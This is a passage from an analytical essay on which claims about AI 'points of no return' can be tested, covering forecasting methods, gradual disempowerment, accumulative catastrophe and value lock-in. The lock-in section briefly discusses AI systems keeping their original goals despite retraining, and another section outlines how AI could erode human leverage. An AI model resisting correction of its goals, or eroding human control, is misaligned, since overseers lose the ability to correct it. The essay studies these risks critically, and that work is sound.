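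Traces can also disappear or never form. If the agency doesn't measure its officials' accuracy before 2030, nobody will be able to tell in 2043 whether that accuracy has recovered. The agency could preserve that evidence cheaply by testing a sample of officials and storing the results with the original cases.

### Following the chain of events

In process tracing, researchers break an explanation of a single case into steps, then check each step against documents and dates. Suppose a government tries to return to human officials and fails. If a loss of skill was the cause, trainees should have been failing their tests before ministers gave up. If most trainees passed and the treasury then refused to pay them, money is the better explanation, and a government willing to spend more might still succeed.

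As Levy points out, this method can't be used to trace events that never happened, so a counterfactual still needs theory to connect its steps. But archives may show what people would have done. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many American officials and scholars believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles if President Kennedy had been tougher beforehand. Lebow reports that this became the conventional wisdom without evidence. Soviet material that emerged decades later suggested that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve.

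Agreement among experts is therefore a measure of opinion, and it can depend on the wording of the question. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. Logically, the two questions should have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent alternatives. Experts might likewise give different dates if asked when AI control would become inevitable and when human control would become impossible.

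### Forecasts with a condition

Forecasters can make their opinions easier to check by attaching a condition, as in "if parliament votes to restore human decisions in 2040, there is a 10% chance of success by 2043". A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.01 if the restoration failed and 0.81 if it succeeded.

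If the vote never takes place, nobody can score the forecast. A pessimist could predict for decades that any attempt would fail and never be proven wrong, because no government tried. A forecast that no parliament will vote for a return by 2040 could be scored, but it concerns willingness to go back rather than ability.

Even a correct conditional forecast may be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Suppose half of all countries would have an 80% chance of restoring human administration if they tried, and the other half would have a 20% chance. If 90% of the better-placed countries try and 10% of the others do, 74% of the attempts will succeed. But if every country had to try, the success rate would be 50%. As with the barometer, what people observe before an intervention can mislead them about its effect.

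A lottery would largely remove this problem. An agency with 200 local offices could ask forecasters how each would cope without AI, then choose 20 at random to go without it for a year. Only the forecasts for those 20 could be scored, but because the offices were chosen at random, the scores would also be a fair guide to the accuracy of the other 180 forecasts. Like results from a trial at one hospital, they would be a poorer guide to forecasts about a whole country giving up AI at once.

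## Which AI claims can be tested and which are metaphors

Evidence can count against a claim about an AI point of no return only if the claim rules something out. Four questions show whether it does:

1. What is the state variable, the quantity that tips?
2. What drives it?
3. Which attempt to go back would fail?
4. What could people observe before the event that would count against the claim?

The claim that experienced colonoscopy doctors permanently lose skill if they rely on software can be tested. The state variable is the share of unaided procedures in which they find an adenoma, and the driver is how much they use the software. The attempt to reverse the loss fails if several hundred unaided procedures don't restore the old detection rate. Doctors who lost skill and then regained it would count against the claim, and a hospital could start looking for them this year.

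Most claims about civilization have weaker answers. They fall into four grades.

| Grade | What researchers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | Make an observation that could refute the whole claim | Colonoscopy doctors don't regain skill they lost to software |
| Testable in parts | Check some of the steps the claim depends on | AI research has begun to accelerate itself |
| Meaningful but not decidable in time | Describe the outcome exactly, but get decisive evidence only once it is too late | Human skill would stay low for a lifetime if every country gave up AI |
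| Untestable as stated | Nothing, because every outcome fits | AI has changed humanity forever |

A claim's grade depends on its wording, not on how likely it is to be true. If a claim depends on five steps, refuting any one of them is enough to refute it, but confirming four doesn't establish it because the fifth could still be false.

### Boundaries that move

Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) announced Silicon Boundaries, a concept the group developed with the research organization Theia Finance Labs. A Silicon Boundary is a threshold beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Crossing one could trigger "irreversible tipping points from which society cannot recover". The concept covers nine dimensions of society, including mental health, democratic stability and financial markets.

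A point where harms overtake benefits need not be a fold. Suppose an amount u of AI use brings benefits of 6u and harms of u². The harms are larger once u passes 6. At u = 7, society is worse off by 7 than it would be without AI, but it can reverse this by cutting its use to 5, which leaves it better off by 5.

The announcement also describes a boundary as the point where AI begins to erode something society needs, such as trust. In the example, harm begins as soon as u rises above 0, and each further increase in AI use does more harm than good once u passes 3. The boundary is therefore at 0, 3 or 6, depending on the definition.

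Jakob Thomä, the head of Theia Finance Labs, said that AI thresholds depend on context, such as safeguards and how society responds, while climate thresholds, such as 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, are relatively clear. This contrast is too strong. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that 1.5°C is a policy benchmark, and that one review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4°C and 8.0°C.

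Researchers can test a claim about a moving threshold if they know what moves it. When the cubic equation includes exchange with neighbours, for example, the fold shifts by a calculable amount. The claim is hard to test if people can move the threshold after seeing the result. If a country used a great deal of AI and remained stable, a defender could say that its strong institutions had raised the threshold. To rule this out, researchers would have to state beforehand how far each safeguard moves it.

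The strongest version of the idea is that heavy AI use can damage an institution so badly that cutting back later won't repair it. That may be true, but the announcement's claim is untestable as stated because it gives no level for any indicator and doesn't specify which repair would fail. This grade could improve, since the research programme plans to develop indicators. The programme also plans to have experts score the boundaries, but those scores would measure the experts' opinions.

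A testable version might read: "In countries where more than half of adults get their news mainly from chatbots, trust in the courts will fall by at least ten percentage points within five years. Trust will stay down for ten years after the share of adults who do this drops below a quarter." Ordinary surveys could test the first sentence, but testing the second would require a country where the share had dropped that far.

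### Slow erosion

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with one that builds up from many smaller disruptions. In the paper's "accumulative" hypothesis, these disruptions weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In its example scenario, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, an AI-driven attack cuts off power on three continents, and markets, health care and public order then fail in turn.

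In Kasirzadeh's account, the state variable is resilience, the driver is the series of disruptions, and the attempt that fails is the attempt to recover from the collapse. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper and treats early warning signals as an open question. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, so a single recovery would not be evidence against her account.

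Her hypothesis is most convincing as a claim about how failures spread. Suppose each failing system brings down g others on average, where g is the loop gain. One initial failure then leads to 1.25 failures in total if g is 0.2, but to 20 if g is 0.95. A trigger that is harmless in one decade can therefore be disastrous in another when g is higher.

Engineers could estimate g from ordinary outages of power, payment and hospital systems. If g stayed near 0.2 for ten years while these systems came to rely heavily on AI, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. A steady rise in g would support the hypothesis, although resilience can also fall without a tipping point, according to *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*.

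The claim that a collapse would be unrecoverable is harder to test. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that their effects are permanent, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. Parts of her hypothesis can be tested. One could sharpen it by predicting that outages of a given size will knock out twice as many other systems in 2031 as in 2026, with the largest increase where operators have automated most.

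Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out a related idea, "gradual disempowerment", in 2025. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes it as an effectively irreversible drift in which "institutions slowly cease to serve human interests". The best argument for it is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need fades, and people lose the leverage they would use to regain their position.

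Parts of this argument can be measured. Treasuries know what share of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, and political scientists can estimate how closely new laws follow voters' wishes. If the wage-tax share fell sharply in many countries and laws still followed voters' wishes as closely as before, that would be evidence against the argument. Norway shows that a government can draw a large income from oil and remain democratic, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs workers.

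Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedbacks that make the damage worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. If the reinforcing feedbacks have a loop gain of 1.2 and resistance subtracts 0.4, the net gain is 0.8, and the loss levels off instead of accelerating.

This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that resistance will be strong enough. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes lock-in and emotional attachment, which could speed up the loss of influence. He concludes that future developments may "branch, reverse, or undergo discontinuous shifts". That conclusion is compatible with almost any outcome and needs to be more specific, as do the accounts he criticizes.

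Researchers could test the two views by comparing regions. If people lose political leverage along with their jobs, the regions where AI replaces most workers should become less able to restrict it. If resistance is the stronger effect, those regions should pass the strictest rules and keep them. Parts of the gradual disempowerment claim can therefore be tested, but comparing regions could not show that the loss of leverage is irreversible worldwide.

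### Lost influence

Kokotajlo ends his post by giving a second definition of his last-chance point: the date when people working to reduce AI risk have "significantly less influence over the course of the future" than they used to. That date may come before they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. Suppose a group could once have cut the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points and can now cut it by four. Its influence has fallen by more than half, but four points is still a significant reduction.

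The state variable in this example is the difference between two probabilities, one if the group does its best and one if it does nothing. Nobody can observe either probability in a single history. The date also depends on the means available. If a dangerous system will come into use in January 2032, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate has to be under way by January 2027, but an emergency order that takes six months can wait until July 2031. These dates all shift whenever the forecast for the system changes.

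Kokotajlo's idea works best as advice on planning. He applies it to careers, and warns that a plan that takes many years to produce results may produce them too late. This warning is sensible even if nobody can find the exact date of the point of no return. A claim that a particular date was the last chance is meaningful, but it cannot be settled in time because most evidence about what the group could still have achieved comes later.

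Claims about political steps towards the outcome are easier to test. Someone who thinks that commercial interests already block any slowdown could predict that the US Congress will pass no law before 2032 that lets regulators stop the training of an AI model. Such a law would refute the prediction. But if none passed, we still wouldn't know whether one would have prevented a catastrophe.

### Values that never change

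Another worry is that AI will fix today's values in place forever. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems allocate resources according to values from one moment in history, and continue to do so after the moral understanding behind those values is gone. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued more cautiously that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years.

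Their case rests partly on the fact that computers can copy information and correct errors in it. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error between checks, a majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%.

Preserving a text is much easier than preserving an institution that obeys it. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of ending must be no more than about one in ten million per year. A thousand years without a failure would show only that the risk was probably below 0.3% per year. The claim is therefore meaningful, but it can't be settled in time. Researchers can test a more limited version now by checking whether AI systems keep their original goals through retraining and attempts to talk them out of those goals. Frequent drift would be evidence against the idea that lock-in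 is easy, though engineers might later find a way to prevent the drift.

*Policy myopia* also makes an almost testable claim. It says that public bodies that lose their experts in long-term planning could in theory rebuild that expertise, but "Rational institutions will not make such investment." A body that did rebuild it would seem to refute this, but a defender could call that body irrational. Without the word "rational", the claim could become a prediction that no national forecasting agency that loses half its experts will replace them within ten years.

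### Claims that the point has already passed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. The sentence therefore claims both that we have entered a state we cannot leave (an absorbing state) and that runaway growth has begun. The evidence for each claim is different.

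Whether a takeoff has started can be partly tested, and most estimates of the loop gain in AI research are still below 1. "Past the event horizon" is untestable as stated because Altman doesn't say what nobody can now undo. He may have meant that no company or government could stop AI from advancing. A testable version of that claim would be "If the five largest AI companies stopped training new models for a year, the best available model would still improve during that year." Until such a pause happens, researchers can at least measure how far behind the other developers are. If they were three years behind, the prediction would look doubtful.

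A system can also cross a threshold and return before the change becomes irreversible, as Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, emphasize about the climate. Anyone who argues that society has passed a point of no return by crossing a threshold, such as the modelled capability threshold of 0.85, therefore also has to show that it is too late to go back.

### Metaphors as warnings

Campaigners might reply that a phrase needn't be exact to be useful. "Point of no return" makes people pay attention to a danger they would ignore if it were described as a list of measurable variables. Climate scientists have had this argument about "tipping point".

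Kopp and colleagues think the phrase "tipping point" does little to advance knowledge or bring about action. They note that researchers have applied it to ocean currents, social cohesion and food waste, which have few dynamics in common. Even the climate examples differ. Ice sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but slow. The decline of Arctic summer sea ice, often listed as a tipping point, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

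Kopp and colleagues' evidence about action is weaker. In a British survey, people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and doubted more that society could respond effectively. In an experiment, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from people who read that the climate would change steadily in how controllable they thought climate change was. Kopp and colleagues suspect that the phrase "tipping point" encourages fear and fatalism, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

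They also worry about false alarms, because many people believe that 1.5°C is a physical tipping point and may trust scientists less if nothing dramatic happens when the world passes it. Last-chance claims about AI have a different problem, since the last chance can pass without anything dramatic happening. If the world were calm a year after Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year" left, that would not show whether he was right.

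Anyone can also use "tipping point" or "point of no return" as a metaphor. In December 2023, Haitham Al Ghais, the head of the oil producers' organization OPEC, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". An AI company could just as easily warn that regulation will push a country's technology industry past a point of no return.

The climate scientist Tim Lenton, who helped popularize the concept, told the climate news site Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established in both climate and social systems". He said that, in his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks, and that Kopp and colleagues had misrepresented efforts to clarify the concept. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis across disciplines that Lenton co-wrote, continues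 those efforts. Another co-author, Avit Bhowmik, accepts that the concept often lacks a clear definition and that this can make real risks harder to identify, according to Karlstad University's *New research clarifies tipping points across systems* (2026).

*To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) defines a tipping event as a lasting change that is out of proportion to its driver and caused by a self-amplifying feedback. Researchers can test for such an event without reversing anything. They first describe how the system responds to its driver in ordinary times, then check whether a later change departs from that pattern. The new pattern must last at least as long as the transition did, and researchers must identify a plausible feedback behind the change.

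Suppose the share of hiring decisions made by people falls by two percentage points a year while AI improves steadily, then drops by 30 points in two years although AI is improving no faster. This could count as a tipping event if the share then settled into a new pattern for at least two more years and records showed that firms had switched because their rivals did. Börner and Dijkstra leave to future work the question of how well their definition suits systems that combine people and technology.

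Even a clear result would not establish a point of no return, because the definition deliberately includes reversible changes. Börner and Dijkstra note that it does so because nobody can verify that a change is irreversible until someone reverses the driver. Their approach makes claims about tipping easier to test by not requiring irreversibility, the property that matters most here.

Lenton's defence is reasonable for the Atlantic circulation, where many models and some evidence from past climates support the idea of two states. It is weaker for AI, where nobody has shown that the relevant threshold exists. Vague language also harms research. Börner and Dijkstra recall catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s for explaining sudden change in fields from biology to linguistics. It fell out of favour partly because people applied it loosely and found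 its claims hard to test.

A metaphor can be a good reason to investigate a danger, but a government can't use it to decide what to do or when. Kopp and colleagues advise researchers to make clear when they are using "tipping point" only as rhetoric. For governments to use the concept, someone has to specify what each public body would do if it knew a tipping point was close but wouldn't do otherwise. For example, a court service that would keep its judges in practice anyway doesn't need a claim about a threshold to make that decision.

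### Acting without proof

A more serious objection is that people who demand proof may wait until it is too late. If the only decisive test of a point of no return is to pass it and try to come back, a government that insists on that test can confirm the claim only by suffering the loss. Climate scientists often argue for precaution on these grounds. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026) write in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that "Uncertain tipping thresholds make precaution essential".

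The objection is correct that an unproven claim can justify action. Suppose there is a 5% chance that handing court decisions to AI will cause a permanent loss worth 100, in the units a government uses to compare costs. Keeping enough judges practiced at deciding cases would prevent the loss and cost 3. Without this precaution, the expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5. That is more than 3, so the government should pay for the precaution even though the loss will probably never happen.

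But the result depends on the 5% probability. The precaution is worth its cost only if the probability is above 3%. At 2%, the expected loss is 2, and the government would do better to save its money. If the precaution would work only half the time, the probability would have to exceed 6%. One expert might put the probability at 1% and another at 10%, and none of the four ecological tests can currently show which is right.

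Partial tests can still change the decision. If the government starts with a 5% probability of a permanent loss, evidence that is 1.7 times as likely without such a loss as with one lowers that to 3%, where the precaution is barely worth taking. A well-designed trial in which judges gave up AI for a year might provide evidence that strong. It would take much stronger evidence to change the decision of someone who started at 50%.

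Some people try to avoid the question of probability by pointing to the size of the loss. It is worth giving up 3 to prevent a loss of 1,000,000, even if the chance of that loss is only about one in 330,000. But then almost any warning would justify almost any precaution, including warnings that contradict each other. Someone could argue that delaying AI would permanently deprive humanity of a cure, and assign that the same tiny probability. To choose between the two warnings, a government needs a reason to think one is more likely, such as a mechanism that researchers have at least partly tested.

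### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a further argument for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. They showed that if development is irreversible and people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has value, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks.

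Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand disability benefits to AI, and could never go back. Doing so would save 3 in the first year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the system would work well, for a gain of 10, and a 30% chance that it would work badly, for a loss of 15. The expected gain from adopting it now is 3 + 7 − 4.5 = 5.5, so on a simple comparison, adopting it now is better than never adopting it.

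If the government instead waits a year and by then knows how well the system works, it will adopt the system only if it works well. It gives up the first year's saving of 3, but its expected gain is 70% of 10, or 7, so waiting is better by 1.5. If the government could easily go back to human officials, it should adopt the system now and drop it after a year if it worked badly, for an expected gain of 10.

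This argument also depends on the chance of a bad outcome, because waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above 20%. The argument can also fail if the delay rules out other options, for example because the officials retire during the year.

Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If nobody tests the system during the year, the government will face the same choice with the same odds, and its expected gain will have fallen from 5.5 to 2.5. A trial in a few offices, with the officials still on the payroll, could provide the missing information while the rest of the country can still choose.
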